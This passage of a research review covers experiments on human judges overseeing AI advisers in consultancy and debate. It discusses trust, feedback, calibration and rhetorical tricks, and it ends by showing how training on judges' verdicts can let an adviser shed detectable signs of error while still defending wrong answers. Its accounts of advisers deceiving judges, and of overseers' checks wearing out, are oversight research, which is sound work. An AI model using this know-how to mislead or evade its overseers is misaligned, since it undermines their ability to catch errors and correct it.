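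### Why trust has little room to grow

Judges relied heavily on the AI from the beginning, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to an adviser once it had proved reliable. In Experiment 4, judges who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time. The rate was 90% after the AI had given four right answers, an increase that could be due to chance, and 55% after a mixed record.

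That comparison probably understates how much a good record can raise compliance, because the AI's claims were true more often in the first conversations than in the last. Jones and colleagues also compared the final conversations after a perfect record with the first conversations of the mixed group, where the AI's claims were true less often. Compliance rose from 74% to 90%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant when the baseline was a broader set of first conversations. Judges' trust in an AI adviser may therefore rise a little when it is right and fall much more when it is wrong, provided that someone tells them about the errors. Without feedback, compliance in Experiment 2 did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

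A perfect record raised the reliability ratings of AI advisers but had almost no effect on those of human advisers, even though judges thought the two groups with perfect records had made errors about equally often. The human advisers' explanations may account for this difference, since they often had to defend answers they did not understand. When assigned the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A judge who hears a bad reason for a right answer may attribute the success to luck. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, in which case judges would treat a machine's past accuracy as better evidence of its future accuracy. Experiment 4 cannot distinguish between these two possible causes.

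### The record and the argument

A hint contains no argument, so a judge can discount it only because of its source. The record affected judges' responses to hints and conversations in much the same way, with a clear effect when judges got feedback and none when they did not. This suggests that judges could have learned mostly to discount the source.

The two effects look more similar on some measures than on others. A perfect record raised compliance by 46 percentage points in conversations and by 19 points with hints. But people rarely followed hints, so odds may be a fairer comparison. The odds of complying were about eight times higher after a perfect record than after a bad one in conversations, and about five times higher with hints, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect on judges' confidence was larger in conversations, but the difference was barely statistically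 significant. Conversation may therefore add to the effect of the record, but the evidence is weak.

Experiment 1 offers another way to separate source discounting from argument scrutiny, because the adviser's final claim was true for some judges and false for others. If a bad record makes people examine arguments more closely, true claims should have a greater advantage over false ones after a bad record than after a good one. Instead, that advantage, measured by how far the claims moved judges' confidence, was 28 points lower after a bad record than after a perfect one. Judges who had learned to disbelieve the adviser seem to have kept disbelieving it when it was right.

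The advantage of true claims was also 37 points higher after a mixed record than after a bad one. Jones and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an adviser that is right half the time gives judges no rule to follow, so they have to look at the argument. The finding needs to be replicated, because there were only about 40 judges for each record and the pattern was weaker in the verdicts than in the confidence ratings.

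### Mistakes and deceit

Judges knew that something was wrong with the adviser but could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. At the end of the experiment, they rated how likely each explanation was for its false statements. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong adviser 5.7 out of 7 for honest mistakes and 5.9 for instructions to mislead, and the mixed adviser 4.9 for both.

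Judges had some evidence when the adviser was always wrong. An adviser guessing at random between two answers has only a one-in-sixteen chance of being wrong four times in a row, so such a run suggests either deceit or a shared misconception. When the record was mixed, judges had very little to help them tell chance errors from deliberate deception, and it would be unfair to blame them for failing to do so.

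If an adviser makes honest mistakes, the judge can find out which subjects it gets wrong and check those more carefully. If it is trying to mislead, it may lie only when it expects not to be caught. Its record on the cases the judge can check would then be almost useless as a guide to the others.

### When the truth has an advantage

Judges who cannot learn how often an adviser is right might still do well if wrong answers are harder to defend. Jones and colleagues found little sign of this among judges who felt unsure. In Experiment 1, compliance in the final conversation was 82% when the AI argued for a wrong answer and 76% when it argued for a right one, a difference that could be due to chance.

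A larger analysis combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the judge and its record did not determine whether its claim was true. Judges complied with 81% of true claims and 71% of false ones, and nearly all of the difference came from judges who started out confident. As initial confidence rose from 50% to 90%, predicted compliance fell from 82% to 60% when the judge's first answer was right, but only from 83% to 77% when it was wrong. Confident judges were therefore more likely to keep their first answer, especially if it was right, perhaps because they had better reasons for right answers.

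Few judges could count on this protection. Judges were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about things they do not know.

The advantage also depended on conversation. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, among judges without feedback, compliance was 81% with true claims and 48% with false ones, a d' of about 0.93. With hints, it was 25% and 32%, so judges could not tell true claims from false ones. Something in the conversation exposed the weakness of false claims, and judges noticed it without being told the answer.

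Part of the advantage may have come from AI advisers that gave up. The AI abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which it defended a right one. When Jones and colleagues excluded these conversations, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although its link with judges' confidence became stronger. Excluding them may overcorrect, since the AI may have given up because the judge had found a real flaw. The newer model in Experiment 4, GPT-5, never gave up in 702 conversations, so judges can't count on this help from future advisers.

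It is also unclear whether the advantage comes from arguing for the truth or from arguing for the answer the AI would give if asked neutrally. These were nearly always the same in these experiments. If training had left an AI with a false belief, it might defend that belief as well as a true one. The results for human advisers are somewhat reassuring, because they argued for right answers about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong as when they had got it right.

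In Experiment 4, judges followed human advisers 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. Judges followed the AI 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. That gives a d' of about 0.82 for judges with human advisers and 0.44 for those with the AI. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the worry that truth has less of an advantage when the adviser is more persuasive.

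Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject knew more of the answers, but they were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, whereas in Carrillo and colleagues' study of opinions, such people changed their minds more. Because the analysis pooled true and false claims, these students may have needed more convincing of any claim without being better at spotting wrong arguments.

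### Why the quiz takers became warier

Liu and colleagues found growing resistance without feedback, and older advice studies found that judges could learn which advisers were accurate. Jones and colleagues found neither effect. Their experiments differ from the earlier ones in several ways, some of which explain the conflict better than others.

The most promising explanation is how much judges already knew. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could answer 70% of the questions without help, and on 12 of the 54 questions more than 90% of them were right. One question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. Anyone who hears Claude argue for Lassie learns that Claude is unreliable, even if no experimenter tells them the answer. But a judge who disagrees with an adviser about a rock in a canoe may reasonably wonder which of them is wrong.

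Jones and colleagues' judges resisted many false claims without feedback, but they kept trusting the adviser that made them. The researchers suggest that these judges felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. After Experiment 2, judges estimated that the always-wrong adviser had been wrong more often than the always-right one, but their final verdicts did not reflect this.

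Judges without feedback can learn whether an adviser is accurate from how often the adviser agrees with them, as they did in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, but only if the judges' own answers are right more often than not. Jones and colleagues' judges had answered exactly half of the first four questions correctly, so they could not tell from agreement whether an adviser was accurate. Giving more weight to confident answers would not have helped much, because the researchers had chosen both right and wrong answers that the judge was confident in.

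Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, likewise found that people without feedback rely on agreement to judge advisers. In a task with dots, they preferred both accurate advisers and advisers who agreed with them, but in a task about dates they preferred only those who agreed. People who got feedback overwhelmingly preferred accuracy. Judges without feedback may therefore learn about accuracy in some tasks but not in others, even when the experimenter hasn't equalized how often advisers agree with them.

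Balanced agreement explains why all the advisers looked alike to Jones and colleagues' judges, but not why the judges kept trusting them. Someone who feels 90% sure of four answers should think less of an adviser that disputes two of them. The judges probably kept their trust because the adviser persuaded many of them to change their answers. Suppose that judges kept every answer the adviser agreed with and, when it disagreed, switched to its answer at the rates in Experiment 3, which were 81% for true claims and 48% for false ones. The always-right adviser would then have matched the judges' final answers in an average of 3.6 of the four conversations, and the always-wrong adviser in 3.0. With feedback, judges would have learned that the first adviser was right in all four conversations and the second in none.

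The number of conversations matters mainly because a small effect takes time to show. Compliance with Claude fell by about one percentage point per question, or only four points over four questions. Liu and colleagues had 354 people talk to Claude for ten questions each, while Jones and colleagues had about 40 judges for each record. Pescetelli and Yeung's judges had 500 trials. But more conversations would not have helped much if agreement had stayed perfectly balanced, because the agreement rates would have stayed the same.

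A rough calculation suggests that the two results might be compatible. On the assumptions above, judges without feedback would have noticed about 0.7 more errors from the always-wrong adviser than from the always-right one. Liu and colleagues found that compliance with Claude was about 12 points lower after a caught error. If each caught error had the same effect here, the gap between the two advisers would be about 8 points. The margin of error was about 13 points in Experiment 2 and 20 in Experiment 3, so either experiment could have failed to detect a gap of that size, although neither showed any sign of one in the expected direction.

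Having only two possible answers is a weaker explanation. Yaniv and Kleinberger had people guess the years of historical events, and each adviser gave an estimate with a range around it. Judges could infer doubt from a wide range, and poor knowledge of history from an estimate such as 1450 for the American constitution. A choice between two plausible options does not give judges such clues. But the judges in Liu and colleagues' quiz and Pescetelli and Yeung's dot task also chose between two answers and still learned, so two-option questions alone do not prevent learning.

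Persuasive language was not necessary for the failure, because judges who saw only hints, with no clever arguments to distract them, also learned nothing from the adviser's record without feedback. Money and instructions may have made some difference. Liu and colleagues paid bonuses for accuracy and warned quiz takers that their partner might not be helpful, while Jones and colleagues paid no bonuses and gave a milder warning that the adviser might not always be correct. An experiment that withheld the answers and varied how much judges knew beforehand would be more informative than further comparison of existing studies.

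The studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that people grow warier of an AI that is wrong half the time, which is easier than learning which AIs to be wary of. They did not test an AI that was always right, and their quiz takers might have grown warier of that one too, especially on questions where they were confident and wrong.

### A dilemma about missing answers

These results create a problem for any method of oversight that expects judges to improve with experience:

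1. Judges learn how far to rely on an adviser only if they find out when it has been wrong.
2. They find this out either because someone tells them the right answer or because they already know enough to recognise the error.
3. Oversight matters most on questions where nobody can supply the answer and the judge does not know enough to recognise an error.
4. Judges therefore cannot learn how far to rely on an adviser where it matters most.

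Good evidence supports the claim that judges learn only if they find out about errors, but it comes from short sessions. Jones and colleagues tested the claim with unpaid students and five brief conversations. A professional judge with months of practice might pick up signs that those students missed, though nobody has shown this.

The most ambitious purpose of oversight is to supervise an AI that knows more than its judges. For that purpose, oversight matters most when people don't know the right answer, because developers who had the answers could train the AI on them directly and would have less need for a judge. But the importance of a case also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and many dangerous decisions concern questions that people can eventually answer, such as whether a patient has a tumour.

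The claim that judges have only two ways to discover an error is the easiest to dispute, because an organisation can also add seeded cases, whose answers it knows. But what judges learn from these cases will carry over only if the AI behaves the same way on the others. Experiment 3 showed that a good record can badly mislead judges when the AI behaves differently.

Judges can still learn from answers that arrive after they have made a decision. Liu and colleagues could mark their forecasts two weeks after the quiz, and an organisation could do the same with an AI's predictions, then tell its judges how accurate the AI had been. This feedback would come too late to change decisions already acted on, but it can improve later ones. It could be simple, since Lu and Yin found that a single figure for a model's accuracy was enough to correct people's reliance on it.

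Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes are often hard to interpret. A job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice, and some historical and personal questions never get a clear answer. Delayed outcomes are therefore most useful when the AI made a specific claim that later events can confirm or refute. Someone also has to record the claim, because a judge who has since read hundreds of other arguments will not remember it well.

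A judge can use an adviser's contradictions as evidence about its reliability without knowing the right answer. If an adviser says one thing in its opening and the opposite in its reply, at least one of the statements is false. A judge who spots this can trust the adviser less without relying on their own answer, as they would have to if the adviser merely disagreed with them.

Some false positions are especially hard to defend without contradiction. One of Jones and colleagues' questions concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but some AI advisers had to argue for day 5, and they gave up in 54% of these conversations. However, the AI never gave up on 11 of the 30 questions. GPT-5 never gave up in the experiment that used it, but that experiment left out two of the questions on which the AI gave up most often.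 Contradictions may therefore be common only where the false answer conflicts with simple arithmetic or logic, and a stronger model may be better at avoiding them.

The most promising way for judges to learn without being told the right answer is to check parts of an argument, which they can often do even when they cannot check its conclusion. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the content of conversations with AI advisers, after comparing its labels with those of two human raters. The advisers made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer, but in only 7% of those in which they defended a right one. If an adviser were right half the time and a judge could check every statement, the conclusion would have about a 93% chance of being wrong when the judge found a false statement, and about a 6% chance when the judge found none. Checking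 would also give the judge a record of the adviser's errors without outcome feedback.

If the adviser is instead right 95% of the time and the other rates stay the same, a conclusion supported by a false statement still has about a 59% chance of being right. For example, GPT-5 defended the right answer to a question about whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball, but it often got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong. In one case it gave about 0.15 mm, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. The judge should count such an error against the adviser's arithmetic, but not necessarily against its conclusion.

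These rates also come from advisers that had no reason to avoid false statements. An adviser facing a judge who checked every fact could still mislead with true statements, by leaving out something important or by applying a sound principle to the wrong case. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. But when defending wrong answers, GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for the older model. Even the trained raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading, so judges would probably find them harder to catch than false ones.

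## What debate experiments show about experienced judges

In a debate, the opponent can point out errors that the judge would have missed. But debate limits what a judge can gain from remembering an AI's past errors, because the same AI usually argues for both answers.

### When distrust cancels out

Suppose that a judge rates the strength of an argument as x and then adds t for their trust in whoever made it. Both numbers are log-odds, so zero means even odds. In consultancy, the verdict depends on

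log-odds that the adviser's answer is right = x + t

The value of t should be about 2.9 for an adviser that is right 95% of the time and zero for one that is right half the time. A weak argument with an x of −1 then leaves the first adviser's answer with an 87% chance of being right and the second's with a 27% chance. A judge who learns that a consultant is less reliable than they thought can therefore give better verdicts without reading more carefully.

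In a debate between answers A and B, the judge compares two such sums:

log-odds that A is right = (x_A + t_A) − (x_B + t_B)

If the debaters are copies of one model, the judge has no reason to trust one more than the other, so t_A equals t_B and only x_A − x_B remains. Distrust could also make the judge give less weight to both debaters' arguments, which would shrink this difference. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 would lower the judge's confidence in A from 73% to 62%. A would still win, so the verdict can improve only if the judge scrutinizes the arguments better.

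The judge's trust in one debater stops cancelling out trust in the other when the judge can tell them apart. A judge who catches one debater in a lie can distrust that debater for the rest of the session and still believe the other. Human debaters are never copies, and a judge may remember that one tends to bluff. Cancelling also does harm when both copies make the same mistake, because the judge may be right to distrust both but still has to choose one of their answers.

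### Judges who saw the answers

The participants in the study by Michael and colleagues come closest to long-serving judges who learn whether their verdicts were correct. The study's AI adviser was GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so the AI results are mainly of historical interest.

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
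|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Human debate beat human consultancy by ten points, a difference only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 as the adviser, the protocols showed no detectable difference. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already given and was poor at arguing for wrong answers.

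Judges scored worse than you would expect from their accuracy. A judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. The penalty for extra rounds explains some of this. Confident mistakes explain much of the rest, since a judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Judges were overconfident in the 90–100% range in all four conditions. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

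These judges were overconfident even though they had a leaderboard, were scored by a rule that penalized overconfidence, and learned the right answer after every session. However, the calibration figures combine sessions from the whole study, so they don't show whether the judges became less overconfident between February and August.

Impatience was another common problem. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond. The scoring rule should have discouraged this. Although it deducts points for each round, a judge who is 90% sure still gains from another round if it raises their confidence by just two percentage points. Michael and colleagues suggest that the rule didn't account for the time and effort of judging another round.

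### A norm against lying

The original debate proposal had judges vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule, partly because their honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and asked judges only to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Judges still usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

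Trusting a debater less after catching them in a falsehood is a form of source discounting. It works in debate because it applies to one debater and not the other, and it helps as long as the debater with the wrong answer gets caught more often. But dishonest debaters occasionally persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied, and at least one honest debater lied on purpose because it seemed the best way to win. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

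The norm of punishing lies is the best sign in this study that judges developed a shared way of judging, but its origin is unclear. Nobody told them to punish lies, but they attended regular group sessions where participants reviewed debates that had gone wrong and discussed how to judge and argue better. The norm could have come from these discussions, from seeing the right answers, or from an attitude to liars that participants already had when they started.

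### Stricter with the AI than with people

The consultancy results show what source discounting might look like. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% means judges accepted about 88% of right answers, which gives a d' of 1.43 and a c of −0.46. With GPT-4 as the consultant, they accepted 74% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of 1.77 and a c of 0.24. So the same judges were lenient towards human consultants and somewhat strict towards the AI.

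Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 lying badly. Judges who caught it lying knew which answer to choose, but the others could never be sure it was honest, which would make them reject some right answers. Experience might have added to the effect, since the AI sessions began late in the study, after many judges had seen a lot of deception.

A better threshold for trusting the consultant would have helped little in either case. With the same sensitivity (d') and no bias toward accepting or rejecting the advice (c = 0), judges' accuracy would have risen from 74% to about 76% with human consultants and from about 80% to 81% with the AI. To match the 84% accuracy of human debate, judges with human consultants would have needed a d' of about 2.0, which only better scrutiny could have provided. When a consultant is right half the time, a judge who isn't already far too lenient or strict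 has little to gain from learning how much to trust the consultant.

Some of the advice from the group sessions did concern scrutiny. Judges learned to ask a consultant to extend its quotations, to present it with their own version of the opposing story, and to ask for evidence against its answer. Other advice exploited GPT-4's weaknesses. When GPT-4 was arguing for a wrong answer, asking it to summarize the whole story could make it reveal the right answer. Tricks like this may not work on newer models, since GPT-5 never abandoned a wrong answer in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

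### Why the sessions do not form a learning curve

Michael and colleagues report accuracy for each condition as a whole, not by how many sessions a judge had completed. Comparing the conditions doesn't reveal the effect of experience either, because they began at different times. Human debates began in February, consultancy began in June, and the AI debaters were added in July. If experience makes judges more accurate, the ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy understates how much an opponent helps. The participants also changed during the study as their availability changed.

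The same people served as judges and debaters, and they received coaching in both roles during group sessions. Judges learned to demand contrary evidence, but dishonest consultants learned to reply that the story contained none. Accuracy could therefore have stayed level for months even as both judges and advisers improved.

Even distrust of the source may not have cancelled out in the human debates. The software hid participants' names until after the session, but the feedback form asked them to guess who else had taken part. With so few people involved, a judge could sometimes have recognised a colleague's style and remembered how honest that colleague had been.

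### Judges who worked without the answers

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions of the same kind but gave judges almost no outcome feedback. They recruited 30 people at $35 an hour. In a week of training, the recruits judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the right answers. In a second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories without seeing the answers. The researchers then kept 21 recruits, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts.

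The feedback recruits received during training included a score designed to reward honest statements of confidence, but many wrongly concluded that they could maximise it by always claiming as much confidence as possible. The researchers removed the score and had the remaining judges spend an hour or two on an online calibration game.

After that, the researchers never showed the judges whether they were right, to reduce learning effects. The judges took part in ten experiments between 9 November 2023 and 26 January 2024. In most of them, two copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the software marked which quotations appeared in the story. In "static" debates, judges only read the transcript, while in "interactive" ones they could comment between rounds. The last column of the table divides the number of earlier verdicts by 21, leaving out the two weeks of training and selection.

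| Experiment | Started | What was new | Earlier verdicts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 November | GPT-4 debaters | 0 |
| 2 | 15 November | GPT-4-Turbo, with the most persuasive of four drafts | 27 |
| 3 | 16 November | Instructions that encouraged more conflict | 34 |
| 4 | 24 November | Drafts revised after criticism; no consultancy | 42 |
| 5 | 30 November | Short and long arguments compared | 58 |
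| 6 | 7 December | Equal total length for debate and consultancy | 86 |
| 7 | 12 December | Interactive sessions only | 101 |
| 8 | 20 December | Main test, with the most persuasive of 16 drafts | 112 |
| 9 | 10 January | Questions without any arguments | 158 |
| 10 | 12 January | Weaker debaters (Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5) | 181 |

In the main test, judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Across the experiments with GPT-4 models, accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%.

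These figures cannot rule out that judges improved with practice over more than 100 verdicts. Each experiment used new questions and changed the debaters or their instructions, so harder questions could have hidden a gain from practice. Some of the experiments were also small. The second had 152 verdicts, and if half of them came from debates, its accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points, which is more than the range from 86% to 92%. Judges also had little room to improve, because even people who have read the whole story get only about 89% of hard questions right, or somewhat more on the clearest ones.

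The last experiment is evidence against a large benefit from practice. The judges had more experience than ever, but they were less accurate with the weaker debaters than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. Honest debaters probably failed to find the important quotations, as they had in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong in the main test. Even an experienced judge who hasn't read the story can't supply what a debater leaves out.

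Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. This difference does not mean that outcome feedback makes calibration worse, because Khan and colleagues used different judges, gave them calibration training and capped their reported confidence at 95%, which by itself prevents the most extreme overconfidence.

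In a survey after the fourth experiment, 81% of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations. This is a sensible defence against fluent argument, since the quotations were the only part the software had checked. But the researchers had designed the task around verified quotations, so the judges may have worked this way from the start.

### What session numbers could show

Both studies recorded enough verdicts for someone to look for learning directly. Michael and colleagues already fitted a model of how likely judge j is to be right in setting s, such as human debate or AI consultancy:

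log-odds of a right verdict = β₀ + β_s + u_j + u_js

Here β₀ is the overall level, β_s is the effect of the setting, u_j is the judge's general skill, and u_js is their particular skill in that setting. The model assumes that each judge's skill stays the same across sessions. Adding a term γ_s × n, where n is the number of sessions the judge has completed, would give a learning rate for each setting.

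AI consultancies seem to be the place to look first, because judges' fitted accuracy varied more there than in human debates. In human debates, a judge one standard deviation below average has a fitted accuracy of about 79%, and a judge one above has about 90%. In AI consultancies, the range is roughly 52% to 97%. Some judges seem to have found ways to expose GPT-4, while others were close to guessing. If the successful judges learned these methods during the experiment, their accuracy should jump at some point in their records, whereas if they were already good at questioning an AI, it should be high from the beginning.

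For consultancy, a re-analysis could also separate better discrimination from a stricter threshold. Let h be 1 when the consultant argues for the right answer and −1 when it argues for the wrong one. Then

z(probability of accepting) = (d' / 2) × h − c

Both d' and c can be allowed to change with n. For debates, the verdicts can reveal only a change in d'.

The main experiment by Khan and colleagues offers the best chance of detecting an effect of experience. Judges answered up to 47 questions over about four weeks, while the models and instructions stayed the same. The software shuffled the questions for each judge, so later questions were no harder on average than earlier ones. With roughly 475 debate verdicts, a comparison of the first half with the second would have a margin of error of about six points, so it could detect a rise in accuracy from 85% to 92% but not a smaller one. The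 same comparison using the 154 human debates from Michael and colleagues would have a margin of nearly 12 points.

Even a clear result would answer only a narrow question. The judges had each given about 112 verdicts before the main test began, so a flat trend could mean that they had never learned anything or that they had finished learning weeks earlier. The result would also cover only practice without feedback. The only data available on practice with feedback are in the smaller, messier dataset.

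The same records could show whether one verdict affects the next. Khan and colleagues worried about this in consultancy. If every judge had seen equal numbers of right and wrong consultants, someone who had agreed with the first few might have started to expect a liar, so the researchers assigned each consultant's side at random. Judges may still have reasoned this way, in which case they would have been more likely to reject a consultant after accepting several in a row.

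Neither dataset can show what happens when judges become experts in the subject. Both research teams never gave a judge two questions about the same story, because the first debate would have revealed information useful for the second. An organisation's judges would judge debates in the same field repeatedly, and might learn enough to catch errors themselves.

### One debate per judge

Two studies from October 2026 used many more people and gave each of them a single debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did so expressly to avoid "cross-debate contamination effects". This is sensible for measuring the effect of one debate, but an organisation that reuses its judges needs to know how earlier debates affect their later judgments.

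The 507 participants considered scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two specific claims, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only funded exploratory research. They then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

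After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Some people also gave verdicts in groups, and pooling their votes raised accuracy further.

The debate result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Accuracy began below 50%, so a debate that merely confused people into guessing would have raised it by almost nine points. The consultancy group began near 50%, so guessing could not have raised its accuracy much. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, so the final accuracy after debate has a margin of error of about ten points, and 50% is within that range. The debates clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but it is less certain how reliably they led people to the truth.

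High confidence was again only a rough guide. Among all participants who read a debate and reported at least 85% confidence, 75% were right.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether learning from a debate carries over to other questions, by having a separate group read a debate on one claim and then answer a different question about the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the plausible range for the second figure is 49% to 67%. If the effect is real, judges who stay with one subject could become better informed with each debate, whether or not they learn anything about the debaters. They could also carry a false belief into the next case if the wrong side had won.

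An earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also divided human judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Its judges gained less from debate, but they also started out more accurate. Unlike in Carro and colleagues' study, each person could judge more than one debate. A design like this could reveal order effects, such as whether people who change their minds in one debate are more willing to do so in the next. The analysis would have to account for judges' prior beliefs, because a sceptic who loses trust in an AI for contradicting them may look just like a judge who has caught it in an error.

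### How much rhetoric moves a verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can win a debate when both sides have the same facts. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story. In the manipulated versions, one debater either repeated early information to anchor the judge, wrote at greater length, used logical fallacies or used jargon. That debater accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

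The 369 participants each judged one debate, after a practice round with immediate feedback. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The effect may be larger than in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way.

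Since the tricks helped both sides equally often, they should have had little effect on average accuracy. If only the side with the wrong answer used them, that side would gain almost nine points and the judge's accuracy would fall by the same amount. If both sides used the same trick, the effects might cancel, much as distrust does, but the experiment did not include such debates.

Recognising the manipulation seemed to help participants resist it. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This gives reason to hope that judges who have seen many debates would be harder to sway. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid putting people on their guard. Participants who had already rejected one side may have been more willing to call it biased, in which case their verdict influenced their answer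 about bias.

Spotting tricks alone would not have made these judges more accurate, because the manipulated side was right as often as the other. They also needed to weigh the evidence well. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In detective stories, the author often plants a physical clue that settles the case, so judges who learned to focus on physical evidence might not be able to use that rule elsewhere.

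The study found an order effect within debates, but not across them. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the gap may mean that two of the mysteries were harder. Swapping the speaking order within each story would help show whether judges prefer the first speaker. Judges who get outcome feedback over many debates could in principle learn to correct such a preference, but they could not notice it from a single debate.

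## When the AI is trained on the judge's verdicts

In the experiments described so far, the AI systems did not learn from the judges' verdicts. When an AI is trained on verdicts, they help determine how its next version argues, so what a judge has learned about one version may not hold for the next.

Suppose a judge notices that an adviser tends to use overconfident words such as "absolutely" when it is wrong, and starts rejecting arguments that contain them. Training rewards the arguments the judge accepts, so the next version of the adviser uses them less often. But toning down an argument is much easier than getting the answer right, so the adviser may keep defending wrong answers in a milder tone. The judge is then relying on a sign that no longer separates right arguments from wrong ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once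 it becomes a target.

### How a sign of error wears out

An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. An adviser defends the right answer half the time. It uses overconfident wording in 60% of its wrong arguments and 20% of its right ones. The judge rejects every argument with overconfident wording and accepts the rest. Each round of training then cuts the odds of that wording to a quarter of their previous value, in both right and wrong arguments, but doesn't improve the adviser's answers.

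| Rounds of training | Wrong arguments with the wording | Right arguments with the wording | Arguments accepted | Judge's accuracy | Accepted arguments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 67% |
| 1 | 27% | 6% | 83% | 61% | 56% |
| 2 | 9% | 2% | 95% | 54% | 52% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4% | 99% | 51% | 50% |

Approval rises from 60% to 99%, which a developer could mistake for progress, but the judge's accuracy falls almost to chance. The judge had learned that an argument without the wording has a 67% chance of being right, which was correct at the time. If they still believe this after three rounds, they are overconfident by 17 percentage points.

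Although about 85% of the few arguments that still contain the wording are wrong, it is now of little use as a sign of error because nearly all wrong arguments lack it. A judge who worked out the current rates would know to be less confident, but would need a different sign to become more accurate.

### Which lessons reach the model

A judge's lesson can wear out in this way only if it changes what training rewards. When developers ask judges which of two arguments is better, the reward model gives each argument a score, R. In the standard formula,

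probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

When a judge loses trust in an adviser and lowers the scores of both of its arguments equally, the difference between the scores stays the same. This source discounting therefore has no effect on training, just as it cancels out in a debate between copies of one model. It doesn't train the adviser to adapt to the judge's distrust or to improve.

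The argument about decay therefore applies mainly to judges who learn to distrust a particular feature, and many judges may never learn to do this. The quiz takers who talked to Claude mostly became stricter about accepting any answer. A judge who never notices that overconfident wording is associated with errors will keep rewarding it.

What a judge learns may also take time to affect the model, because developers often keep old verdicts in the training data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small language models over four rounds, collecting new verdicts each time, and got the best results by keeping all the earlier ones. But the judge was a larger model with fixed preferences, so its old verdicts never went out of date. If a human judge began to reject overconfident wording in the third round, their verdicts from the first two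 rounds would still count in its favour.

Some judges' verdicts are never used in training. If a hospital does not share its radiologists' decisions with the developer, the AI cannot adapt to them, although the next version may still differ for other reasons. But a developer who releases whichever version users like best is selecting for approval, even without training on it.

### When human approval is the target

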